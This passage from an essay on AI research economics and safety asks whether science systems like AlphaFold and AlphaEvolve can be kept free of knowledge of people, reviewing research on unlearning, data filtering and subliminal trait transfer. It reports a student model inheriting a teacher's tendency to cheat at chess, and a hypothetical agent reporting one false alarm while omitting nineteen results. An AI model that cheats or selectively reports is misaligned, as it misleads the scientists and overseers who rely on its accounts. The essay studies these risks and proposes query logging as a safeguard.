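AT&T also had few other uses for its scientists. The US government sued the company under the antitrust laws in 1949, and they settled in 1956 with a consent decree. AT&T agreed to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications and government work, and to license its existing patents to almost anyone for free. Bell Labs had invented the transistor, but AT&T couldn't build a commercial computer business on it. In the example of the lab with 100 researchers, the decree kept *a* low because AT&T couldn't move a physicist to a more profitable product that it wasn't allowed to sell.

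The transistor and information theory both came before the 1956 decree, so the telephone monopoly seems to have mattered more than the decree's ban on other businesses. Most people at Bell Labs worked on equipment for the telephone network, and a much smaller group did the research that made the lab famous.

A second antitrust case ended the subsidy that had protected Bell Labs for decades. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and with them the payments they had made for research. It kept Bell Labs and was now free to sell computers, but it had to compete for long-distance customers. Research gradually shifted towards AT&T's product needs. Good science continued for some time, including Steven Chu's work in 1985 on cooling atoms with lasers, which later won a Nobel Prize. In 1996 AT&T spun off most of the laboratory as part of Lucent, an equipment maker, which suffered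 badly when the telecommunications boom collapsed a few years later. By 2008, more than twenty years after the subsidy ended, Lucent's successor, Alcatel-Lucent, was withdrawing from basic physics.

DeepMind's early years at Google were fairly similar. Search advertising was very profitable and faced little competition, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google was under little pressure to use DeepMind's researchers for anything but science, though no regulator required it to spend the profits that way. DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2 during this period. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, the researchers became valuable in a product race that Google was afraid of losing.

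Revenue from a general assistant is much less protected from competition than telephone or search revenue used to be. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell assistants, customers can switch between them fairly easily, and each company has reason to think that a few more good researchers might put it ahead. An assistant maker with no serious rivals could fund science as patiently as AT&T did, but its customers would probably pay higher prices as a result, as telephone customers did. Long-distance prices fell substantially after AT&T was broken up in 1984.

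## What a science system inherits from a general model's weights

A hybrid developer that keeps its science team together still has to decide what the team's systems start from. The company's general model can already read papers, write code and follow an argument. How much of its knowledge of people reaches the science system depends on which of four ways the team uses to build it:

- Training from nothing. The network starts with random weights and learns only from scientific data, as AlphaFold and GNoME did.
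- Fine-tuning. The team takes a base model, meaning a trained model whose weights are the starting point for further training, and trains it on scientific material. OpenAI almost certainly made GPT-Rosalind this way.
- Distillation. A separate network learns from a general model's outputs. AlphaProof is a partial example, since Gemini translated its practice problems.
- Calling a general model at run time. The science system sends requests to a general model while it works, as AlphaEvolve does with Gemini.

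Most of the evidence on what a system inherits comes from research on narrower subjects, especially biology that could help someone build a weapon. Nobody appears to have tried to remove a whole human model from a language model, so applying these results to human models is an inference, and it is weaker for some methods than for others.

### Training from nothing

A network that starts from random weights can learn about people only from its data. Scientific data contains some information about them, because scientists choose what to make and measure. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, tested how much of this information a simple program could recover from molecules. They used ChEMBL, a public database of drug research, and linked each molecule to the authors who reported it. They kept 1,815 authors, each with more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules.

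The program predicted who made a molecule from its structure alone. Its top prediction was right 27% of the time, and its top five included a correct name 60% of the time. Predicting from how often each author appears would have scored 0.03% and 0.15%. No core structure appeared in both the training and the test data, so the program couldn't succeed just by matching near-copies.

Blevins and Quigley then trained a second program to predict whether a molecule would act on a particular protein. It received the protein's name and the first program's list of probable authors, but no description of the molecule. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.652, while a program that saw the molecule's structure scored 0.656. Laboratories tend to work on the same proteins for years, so a molecule in a laboratory's usual style probably acts on one of that laboratory's usual targets.

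The second result may owe less to the chemists' habits than it seems. Blevins and Quigley found that they could recover much of a molecule's structure from its list of probable authors, so the second program may have been relying partly on ordinary chemistry. They had also supplied the authors' names as labels. A system given no names could still learn that certain kinds of molecule go together, but it would have no basis for connecting the pattern with a person.

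So even purely chemical data contains a little information about what some people want. That is far too little for the manipulation that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, since knowing which protein a laboratory prefers doesn't help anyone persuade its director to do something. A developer can check how much a system relies on these patterns by testing it on molecules from authors absent from the training data.

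Scientists use papers to argue, answer objections and explain things to readers they have never met, so a language model trained only on papers would probably learn a good deal about how people think. Nobody seems to have measured how much. Researchers could test this directly by training identical networks separately on physics papers, formal proofs and novels, then comparing how well they answer questions about what a character in a story believes. Until someone does, a developer that wants a restricted system should train it on measurements and formal data, and treat papers like other human writing.

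### Fine-tuning and unlearning

A fine-tuned science system starts with everything the base model learned about people, and further training on proteins removes little of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. The model can seem to have lost an ability that it has only stopped using.

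Developers can try to remove a subject from a finished model by training it to do badly on that subject while still doing well on everything else. Researchers call this machine unlearning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether it could work under ideal conditions. They trained a network with 100 million weights on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone.

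Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual network to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two gave almost identical outputs. Judging by its answers, the bilingual network appeared to no longer know Korean. But when they trained both networks on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only one, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network. A parallel experiment with arithmetic gave the same pattern.

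Two networks can behave alike even though one still holds knowledge that the other never had. Many studies have found that later training can bring back knowledge a model has unlearned. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, ordinary training on unrelated material, not intended as an attack, quickly undid one of the strongest unlearning methods available.

This matters for a science system because its developers will want to keep improving it. They may, for example, ask scientists to comment on its reasoning, and Garrabrant and Shah agreed that such feedback carries some information about the people who give it. A small leak of this kind should stay small in a network trained from scratch, but it might help restore the old human model in a network that has unlearned one. The developers might get little warning, because a test of the system's answers before the leak would have shown no sign of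 a human model.

### Keeping the subject out of the base model

A developer can instead leave a subject out of the base model's training text. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Their strict filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to hazardous biology. In a less strict version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

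The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the hazardous-biology test, but about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning the subject for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

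Those 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the original training, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge is a small amount. They suggest that a shortage of good text on the subject may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing, since the test materials and data they relied on cost more than $200,000 to produce. A human model would not have this protection, because text that reveals how people think is everywhere, and a company that sells an assistant has already collected vast amounts of it.

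Filters can also work on individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge this way and lost less of the knowledge they wanted to keep than when they dropped whole documents. Filtering made their largest models need 7,000 times as much compute to learn the removed subject, and the effect grew with model size. A token filter might suit scientific papers because it could keep a measurement and drop a sentence written to impress a reviewer.

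Any filter will miss some material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, try to limit the damage by confining a subject to a few weights that the developer can later delete. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text, and set aside a small part of each layer for biology. Training then worked as follows:

1. When an article's label said "biology", only the reserved weights could change.
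2. For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights were off, so the rest of the network learned to manage without them.
3. The remaining articles could change any of the weights.
4. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero.

The method works even when some labels are wrong. Once the reserved weights handle most of a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change them more than it changes the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with a fifth of the Spanish (about 144 million tokens) left unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it would be, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network.

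The biology model also took 350 steps to relearn its missing subject, as long as a model trained on strictly filtered text. A model that had learned biology and then been trained to forget it took 50. Training the biology model this way took about 5% or 6% more computing for the same general performance. These models are tiny by current standards, though, and Shilov and colleagues measured how well they predicted text, not what they could do with the knowledge.

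To illustrate what this could mean for a human model, suppose a developer has a trillion tokens of scientific text, a tenth of which reveals something about people, and a filter catches 99% of that tenth. The filter would miss a billion tokens, the same amount of Korean text that Lee and colleagues' small network learned from. In Spanish tests with up to 40% of the text unlabelled, Shilov and colleagues measured leakage of between 0.5% and 2%. If the developer used reserved weights and leakage stayed in that range, the missed text would have the effect of only 5 million to 20 million tokens.

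The example is optimistic because it assumes that a filter can recognise information about people. Spanish and most biology are easy to recognise, but a text also conveys information about people through what its author chooses to explain, the order of the explanation, and what the author assumes readers already know. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and works poorly for broad tendencies such as rudeness. A human model fits neither description well, because it is a kind of knowledge but almost every document teaches some of it.

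Lee and colleagues did remove something broad, Korean, which was half of their training text, but Korean and English overlap very little. Their arithmetic experiment, which tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, is closer to separating science from knowledge of the people who write about it. One unlearning method left the model with 80% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, and another left it with 62%. Knowledge of people is probably even harder to separate from scientific reasoning, because people learn and teach that reasoning by explaining it to one another.

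Reserved weights would still appeal to a hybrid developer because, as Shilov and colleagues point out, one training run produces two models, one with the removable knowledge and one without it. For a few per cent more computing, a company could sell the full model as its assistant and give the other to its scientists. But if the removable knowledge is a model of humans, most of the training text would have to train the reserved weights. The scientists might then get a model that had learned from little besides equations and measurements, which they could have trained from scratch.

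### Distillation

Distillation can make unlearning harder to reverse. After finding that the bilingual network still retained Korean, Lee and colleagues used three standard unlearning methods to suppress the language, then trained a randomly initialized student network to imitate the result. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a network never trained on Korean. It had learned from the teacher's outputs, so it had little chance to pick up an ability that remained in the teacher's weights but didn't show in those outputs.

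Training a new student network from scratch takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly scrambling the unlearned network's weights with random noise and then repairing the network through distillation. Heavier scrambling made the unlearning more durable but took more computing to repair. At its strongest, this version matched a network trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computing. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training text.

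The results were weaker on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied the scrambling method to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. The model then relearned these subjects more slowly, but its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%. They think the repair used too little text, only 0.015% as much as Gemma's original training.

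A developer could in principle use the same method to remove a model's knowledge of people, by making a copy of Gemini behave as though it had none and training a new network to imitate that copy. The first step is difficult because Gemini's answers are full of choices about what a reader will understand or want next, and the copy would have to stop making those choices while still explaining science. If any of that behaviour survived, the new network would learn it.

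#### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its teacher's outputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give the teacher an instruction saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators, and train a second copy of the same base model on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy names cats far more often than before training.

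Cloud and colleagues found that the preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, outline the theory behind this. Let Δ be the change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. For a particular input, let J record how much each output would move if each weight moved slightly. As long as the changes are small, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by JΔ. A student that starts from the same base and takes one training step towards the teacher's output, with step size η, changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

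Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student partly towards the teacher's weights or has no overlap with the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student started from different weights from the teacher's, because the same position in its network may have a completely different function.

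Tang and colleagues used small language models, most with 160 million weights, to test how much the shared base matters. They counted how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and measured how much the probability of naming it rose among those students.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison | Median rise among those students |
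|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base, but a shared base makes a large difference. There were exceptions to the medians, and the largest rise between models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. Other tests with larger models gave similar results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model trained on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model named cats in a few per cent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student trained on the same lists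 named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The same paper cites evidence that traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary writing than through numbers.

Checking the content of the training data may not stop the transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number lists with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. No individual list contains anything suspicious, because the signal is in the frequencies.

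Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared only with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the originals unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions before a question. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt included the opening instruction used in training, and in 13% without it, up from a starting rate of 9%. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all the weights, but in a much smaller model. The effect is real, but developers can't yet predict when it will occur.

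Most of these experiments also involve very simple traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that a student that starts naming owls may have acquired the teacher's preference for them or may only have become more likely to mention them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show that more complex abilities can also pass from teacher to student. They taught a 35-billion-weight model an arbitrary rule for turning four numbers into four others, then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's word lists and its answers to unrelated questions, with all digits removed.

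The teacher accounted for 92% of the variation in the correct answers and the student for 38%. A simple linear formula accounted for 27%, so the student had learned part of the rule. This required training on the teacher's probabilities for each next word, and a student trained only on the words themselves scored zero. Words alone were enough for counting letters, an easier skill. A student's accuracy at it rose from 27% to 60% after training on unrelated answers from a teacher that counted letters well.

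#### What this means for a science system

A science system fine-tuned from Gemini already has Gemini's model of humans, which is a larger problem than subliminal learning. Training the system on Gemini's outputs could still pass on unwanted habits. Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher model a strong tendency to cheat at a computer chess game, and a student model trained only on number lists from the teacher tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11%.

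A company could train an assistant and a stripped science model in a single run, as Shilov and colleagues suggest, and later use the assistant to teach the science model. This is probably the riskiest arrangement, although it looks the most economical. The two models would share a base, and hidden transfer is strongest between models that do. The assistant's lessons might therefore restore some of what the company had removed, even if they contained no mention of people. None of these experiments tested that combination, but a developer should rule it out before relying on the science model's lack of the removed knowledge.

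A network with its own starting weights is much safer. AlphaProof, for example, learned mainly from whether Lean's checker accepted its proofs, not by imitating Gemini's probabilities. Gemini's wording of the translated problems may have influenced AlphaProof slightly, but probably less than the mathematical text in its early training did.

### Calling a general model at run time

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini without copying its knowledge into new weights, so the team only has to disconnect Gemini to remove the system's model of humans. Until then, the complete system has all of Gemini's model of humans, which may improve with each new version.

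Connecting a restricted system to a general model can also cancel the benefit of filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on the subject they had filtered out and gave their models a short scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well on this version of the test because they could use the information supplied with the question, even though they had never learned the subject.

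A restricted reasoner that could consult Gemini would be in the same position. Even with no information about its reviewers, it could use Gemini to predict which version of a plan they would prefer. How much this matters depends on the system's inputs. A system that accepts ordinary language could immediately use a description of someone's character, while AlphaFold, which accepts molecular sequences, could not.

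### Which method keeps the restriction

Of the four methods, only training from scratch on measurements or formal data reliably keeps a model of humans out of the science system. The table compares its costs with those of the other three.

| Method | What enters about people | Can the developer remove it? | What the science system gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from nothing | Faint traces of researchers' choices | There is little to remove | Language, broad knowledge and much general reasoning |
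| Fine-tuning a general model | The whole human model | Not reliably | Very little |
| Fine-tuning a base model with people filtered out | Whatever the filter misses | Nobody has tested it | Probably most of what the base model would have learned from text |
| Distilling into a fresh network | Whatever the teacher's outputs reveal, and possibly a little more | Partly, by limiting what the teacher supplies | Abilities that the teacher can't show within those limits |
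| Calling a general model at run time | The whole human model, while connected | Yes, by disconnecting it | Nothing until the developer disconnects it, and then all the general model's help |

Narrow predictors like AlphaFold lose little when trained from scratch. Distilling a general model such as Gemini into a network with its own starting weights can also come close to keeping the restriction if the general model supplies only material that a computer can check, such as formal mathematics. The developer would have to leave out Gemini's written explanations, even though they would probably make the new network reason better.

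A restricted system that reasons about science in general is a much harder case. Fine-tuning a general model would give the system that model's knowledge of people as well as its reasoning, while training from scratch would provide neither. The most promising compromise is to suppress the general model's knowledge of people and distil the result into a new network. Lee and colleagues have shown that this method can remove a language or arithmetic from small models, but nobody has shown that it can remove knowledge of people and still leave a model that reasons well about science.

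## What passes between the two sides through computers, tools and staff

A science system trained from scratch has none of the assistant's weights, but its builders work in the same company as the assistant's team. They use the same chips, share results, let the company's general agents query their models, and sometimes change teams. Most of these links give the science system no knowledge of people. The main exceptions are a general agent that operates the system on a scientist's behalf, and user information that gets into the training data.

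### Faster computing for Gemini

Under the proposal, the assistant's revenue pays for the science AI. At Google, the science side also helps the rest of the company, because AlphaEvolve has made Google's computers more efficient.

Google's data centres rely on Borg, software that decides which machine each job runs on. Every job needs some processing power and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are stranded until a job finishes. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule for ranking the machines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives the machine a score of

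−(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

and Borg prefers higher scores. A machine where the job would take 25% of both resources scores −2.5. One where it would take 10% of the processing power and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. The rule therefore favours machines where the job uses up both resources at about the same rate, which leaves less of either one stranded.

Novikov and colleagues first scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. They then tested the highest-scoring rule on more recent workloads and deployed it across the company. Measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. This is the most convincing of AlphaEvolve's results for Google because the company measured it in normal operation.

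AlphaEvolve also sped up Gemini's training by improving a kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a chip, in this case matrix multiplication. A large matrix doesn't fit in a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts it into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the tiles. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, then used half to search for the rule and the rest to test it, timing the kernel on actual chips. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve had no information about the hardware and worked only from these timings.

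The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the engineers' own rule, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time. If a flagship model costs $2 billion to train, a 1% saving is worth $20 million, more than 50 times the estimated cost of training AlphaFold 3.

In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues reported further gains. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data), work that had previously taken people months. In Spanner, one of Google's main databases, it reduced "write amplification", the amount of data physically written for each unit the database is asked to store, by 20%. Its suggestions for compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. Novikov and colleagues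 don't explain in the update how Google measured these results, so the figures are weaker evidence than the scheduling result.

The same update reports that a circuit proposed by AlphaEvolve is now part of Google's next generation of AI chips. The 2025 paper also described a simplified circuit, but noted that standard chip-design software later found the same simplification independently. If this is the same circuit, Google would have got the benefit without AlphaEvolve.

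Kohli and Lue note that AlphaEvolve has helped train the language models it runs on. A better Gemini should make AlphaEvolve better, so the improvements could build on one another. A 1% saving doesn't compound automatically, though, because the next version of Gemini already has the faster kernel and AlphaEvolve has to find a new saving elsewhere.

Many of these results concern computing because AlphaEvolve needs a program to score its answers. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists algorithms and compiler optimisation among the tasks that suit this approach. Google can time a kernel in seconds, while a chemist may need weeks to test a molecule. A company with a tool like AlphaEvolve will therefore find many quick uses for it in its own data centres, whatever its developers originally intended.

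### AlphaChip

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so its results come partly from Gemini. AlphaChip is a better example of a restricted system that helps the assistant. It arranges the large components of a computer chip, such as blocks of memory, and it learned from chip designs rather than human writing.

AlphaChip treats chip layout as a game. Starting with an empty grid, it places one component at a time, and other software then fits the much smaller parts around them. The finished layout's score depends on the estimated length of the wires, how crowded they are and how tightly the parts are packed. AlphaChip learns by trial and error to get better scores. It trains on earlier chips, so it can apply what it has learned about which components belong near one another to a new chip.

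Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its TPUs, the chips that train and run Gemini. Researchers disagree about how much AlphaChip helps. A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that older techniques often did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had not first trained the method on earlier chips and had used too little computing power. Hassabis told Albergotti (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*, that AlphaChip "helps with some aspects" of design. He added that chip designers work two or three years ahead, so an improved layout takes years to benefit Gemini.

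### Whether the science pays its own way

These savings should count as income in Faulhaber's incremental-cost test. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other equipment in the third quarter of 2026. If better scheduling let it buy 0.7% less, it would save about $360 million a quarter. The actual saving is probably much lower, because the scheduling rule saves ordinary processing power and memory, and much of the spending goes on AI chips. But even a third of that saving, $120 million, would nearly cover the hypothetical restricted-science budget of $125 million a quarter, so DeepMind's science systems, taken as a group, may need no subsidy.

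Alphabet could stop work on every protein, crystal and weather model, including AlphaFold, and still keep AlphaEvolve's savings. Executives who fund the projects with the highest returns would expand the ones that make computing cheaper and see no reason in these figures to protect the others. Scientists who want to keep their budgets may also start choosing problems that are useful for Gemini.

AlphaEvolve also helps outside science and computing. The advertising group WPP used it to refine models that work on campaign data, and Novikov and colleagues report that the models' accuracy rose by 10% compared with versions people had tuned by hand. These models presumably predict how people respond to advertisements, so a tool from DeepMind's science group has probably already helped a customer build a better model of human behavior.

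### A general agent with a restricted tool

Gemini can use AlphaFold without being merged with it. In Google Antigravity, a platform for AI agents, an agent can call outside tools through "skills", which are written instructions, usually with some code, that tell the agent when and how to use a tool. The Science Skills bundle includes one for AlphaFold's database.

The AlphaFold skill is very narrow. According to a listing by Tessl, a company that catalogues skills, it takes a protein's identification number in UniProt, a public catalogue of proteins. If the user supplies only the protein's name or its amino acid sequence, the instructions tell the agent to ask for the number. A question about a mutation in AK2, the gene that Google's researchers studied in their own test, might go like this:

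1. A scientist asks in ordinary language how the mutation could cause disease.
2. The agent compares the question with the descriptions of its skills and decides which ones to use. It gets the identification number for the AK2 protein.
3. The AlphaFold skill looks up the number and returns the stored structure, with a confidence score for each part of it.
4. The agent sends the mutation to AlphaGenome, which predicts how it would change the activity of genes.
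5. The agent decides what the two results mean together and writes an answer for the scientist.

AlphaFold's neural network doesn't run during this exchange, because the database already holds its prediction. AlphaGenome may have to make a new prediction, but it receives only DNA. Neither model receives any information about the scientist or changes as a result of the exchange.

This arrangement keeps an important benefit of the restriction. The database returns the same structure for AK2 to a student, a sceptical reviewer and an investor, because AlphaFold's prediction could not depend on who would read it. Anyone who doubts the agent's account of the structure can look up the same number and compare. If the structure is wrong, the error comes from something about the molecule, and a laboratory can eventually discover it.

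But the agent has a human model, and it chooses what to ask the tools and which answers to pass on. Suppose AlphaGenome wrongly flagged 5% of harmless mutations (an invented figure), and an agent checked 20 harmless mutations for a scientist hoping to find the cause of a disease. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If there were one false alarm and the agent reported only that result, AlphaGenome would have done no worse than usual, and the scientist could repeat the query and get the same answer. The report would still be misleading because it left out the other 19 results.

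A complete record of the agent's queries would expose this. A reviewer who saw 20 queries would expect about one false alarm, and so wouldn't be impressed by a single hit. Antigravity already supports "hooks", pieces of code that run automatically at set points in an agent's work, and a hook could save every query and its result. The software would have to keep this record itself, since an agent that can mislead in its report could also mislead in its own notes. On its *Gemini for Science* page, Google promises results that scientists can verify and that are "legible at every step". This suggests that it sees the need for something similar, although it presents the idea as good scientific practice.

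Records cannot remove the combined system's model of humans, though. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a powerful system that understands both its subject and its reviewers. An agent that uses AlphaFold and AlphaGenome as tools is closer to such a system than the agent or either tool is alone. Google is encouraging scientists to work this way by offering 10,000 of them free access to the highest tier of Antigravity.

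Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* describes Antigravity as a single "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools, shared by Search, the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google's developer service. Improving the harness for shoppers or programmers can therefore change how an agent handles protein structures. Sharing one harness is efficient for Google, but scientists who rely on the agent depend on choices made for quite different customers.

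### Hassabis on separate tools

Tools like AlphaFold will stay separate only if Google has a reason not to build their abilities into Gemini. Hassabis has discussed this several times, and his reasons concern performance, not safety. The Decoder reported that, before Gemini came out, he suggested a central model could act as a switch, sending each query to the right specialised tool. By January 2025 he had a more detailed view, telling Albergotti that extra training in mathematics or coding can improve a model's general reasoning, while training on a subject such as chess could weaken its other abilities. A developer therefore has to judge when to put a skill in "the single brain" and when to have the model call a separate tool.

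Hassabis thinks protein structure should be left to a specialised tool. In an April 2026 interview, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he said that putting all the proteins into Gemini would harm its language skills. He expected general systems such as Gemini and Claude to use specialised ones like AlphaFold. "I don't think we're going to have it just in one giant brain," he said. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he gave the more theoretical reason that any finite system has to specialise to some degree because its time and memory are limited.

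He has also seemed to expect the opposite. In *Decoding DeepMind's Vision*, aipositive quotes him in August 2025 predicting that DeepMind's specialised models would converge into an "omni-model" with all their abilities, "perhaps in one big model". The two views are easier to reconcile if the omni-model combines models of language, images, video and the everyday physical world, which help one another, but leaves out subjects like protein folding. This is an interpretation, as he doesn't draw that line himself.

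If Hassabis is right, a hybrid developer would lose less by restricting narrow predictors than by restricting general reasoners. Google would keep protein and genome models separate anyway because they work better that way, so it would lose nothing by restricting them. But he wants mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning in Gemini because they improve everything else it does. A restricted system for general scientific reasoning would have to do without that combination of skills, which Google considers valuable.

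The separation may not last even for narrow predictors. Hassabis told Albergotti that deep scientific problems would need their own systems "for a little while", until general models became fully general. He has also suggested that a general model might one day train specialised tools. Such a tool could still be restricted if it learned from measurements. But if it learned from the general model's outputs, it could pick up some of that model's traits, as in the distillation experiments, and its developers might not notice.

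### Chips and code

Sharing chips does not weaken the restriction. When a chip switches from serving Gemini users to training a protein model, the software loads different weights and data. The protein model learns only from that data, so it doesn't pick up Gemini's knowledge of people. Hassabis told Albergotti that Google moves chips between tasks within a few seconds, which makes it easier to take them away from a science team at short notice.

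The two sides don't always want the same hardware. According to Hassabis, DeepMind prefers TPUs for training large models whose design is settled. For science it makes a lot of use of GPUs (graphics chips), which suit experiments with new designs. The pressure to share hardware comes mostly from Gemini. Fortune (2026) reports that Google merged its AI teams to pool the enormous computing power that models like Gemini need.

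Likewise, training code that adjusts a network's weights or spreads work across a thousand chips contains no facts about what people want, even if its developers wrote it for an assistant.

Code that a general model writes for a science system needs a little more care. AlphaEvolve has improved several narrow models, including DeepConsensus, a Google Research model that corrects DNA sequencing errors. Novikov and colleagues report that this cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. They also used AlphaEvolve on a neural network that plans how to run an electricity grid, and the share of problems for which the network found a workable plan rose from 14% to more than 88%.

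Neither network gains a human model just because Gemini suggested changes to its code. It could gain one if the new code changed its training data, for example by adding scientific papers or Gemini's outputs. A developer can guard against this by letting AlphaEvolve edit the network's design but not the list of data sources. A person should still read the code, because good scores don't show everything a program does.

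### Data stores, logs and feedback

Sharing data is a much bigger concern than sharing chips or code. A company that sells an assistant has a great deal of human writing, and its engineers make data easy to find and reuse. A shared collection labelled "chemistry" may include discussions between chemists as well as measurements. A science team that trains on it may not realise how much information about people it has added to its training data.

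Logs that look purely scientific can still reveal something about people. The queries to a protein server show which proteins interest researchers. If a team used those queries to choose its next training examples, the model would become slightly biased towards popular proteins. AlphaFold already has a similar, harmless bias from the Protein Data Bank. An agent's logs are a more serious concern because they may also contain what the scientist hoped to find and how they reacted to the answer.

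User feedback is worse still. If 3 million researchers each rated ten predictions as helpful or unhelpful, the 30 million ratings would take up less than 4 megabytes at one bit each. This is tiny compared with the data that trains a modern network, but all of it is about what people approve of. A network trained to predict the ratings would have a human model, even if a crude one. Training a science system to earn better ratings would push it towards predictions that look right to its users, as Kumar and Garrabrant feared.

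No public evidence shows that Google trains AlphaFold or AlphaGenome on ratings or conversations, so the danger here is conjecture. Google does have a reason to use such data for its assistants. When Albergotti asked whether products such as Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser, could supply data, Hassabis agreed and said Google could use anything "with the right permissions", especially to improve those same systems. He was talking about general products, so his answer doesn't show that science teams do the same.

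The permissions he mentioned wouldn't protect the restriction, because a model trained on a conversation learns about people even if the user agreed to share it. A science team needs its own rule about what may enter training, and the simplest would allow only listed types of data, such as measured structures, DNA sequences and calculated energies. As with training from scratch, this would weaken a narrow predictor only a little, but a general scientific reasoner much more.

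### What staff bring with them

Google's publications show that the two sides work closely together. AlphaEvolve began with 18 developers, and Novikov and colleagues thank about 40 more people for leading its applications. Those thanked include Rohin Shah, who argued against restricting what AI learns about people. Several groups, including Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, developed Gemini for Science together, according to Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026). Staff also move between the two sides. John Jumper, for example, went from AlphaFold to coding.

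It is well documented that these people bring methods with them. In the interview transcribed by StationLM, Hassabis says that the "thinking" in today's leading language models draws on work done for AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. DeepMind is now revisiting some of its older ideas for use in general models, including Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences of moves, concentrating on the promising ones. He also told the journalist Kantrowitz that he hoped to bring new research ideas into the main version of Gemini. These are a leader's recollections and plans, so they don't show how much any one idea contributed.

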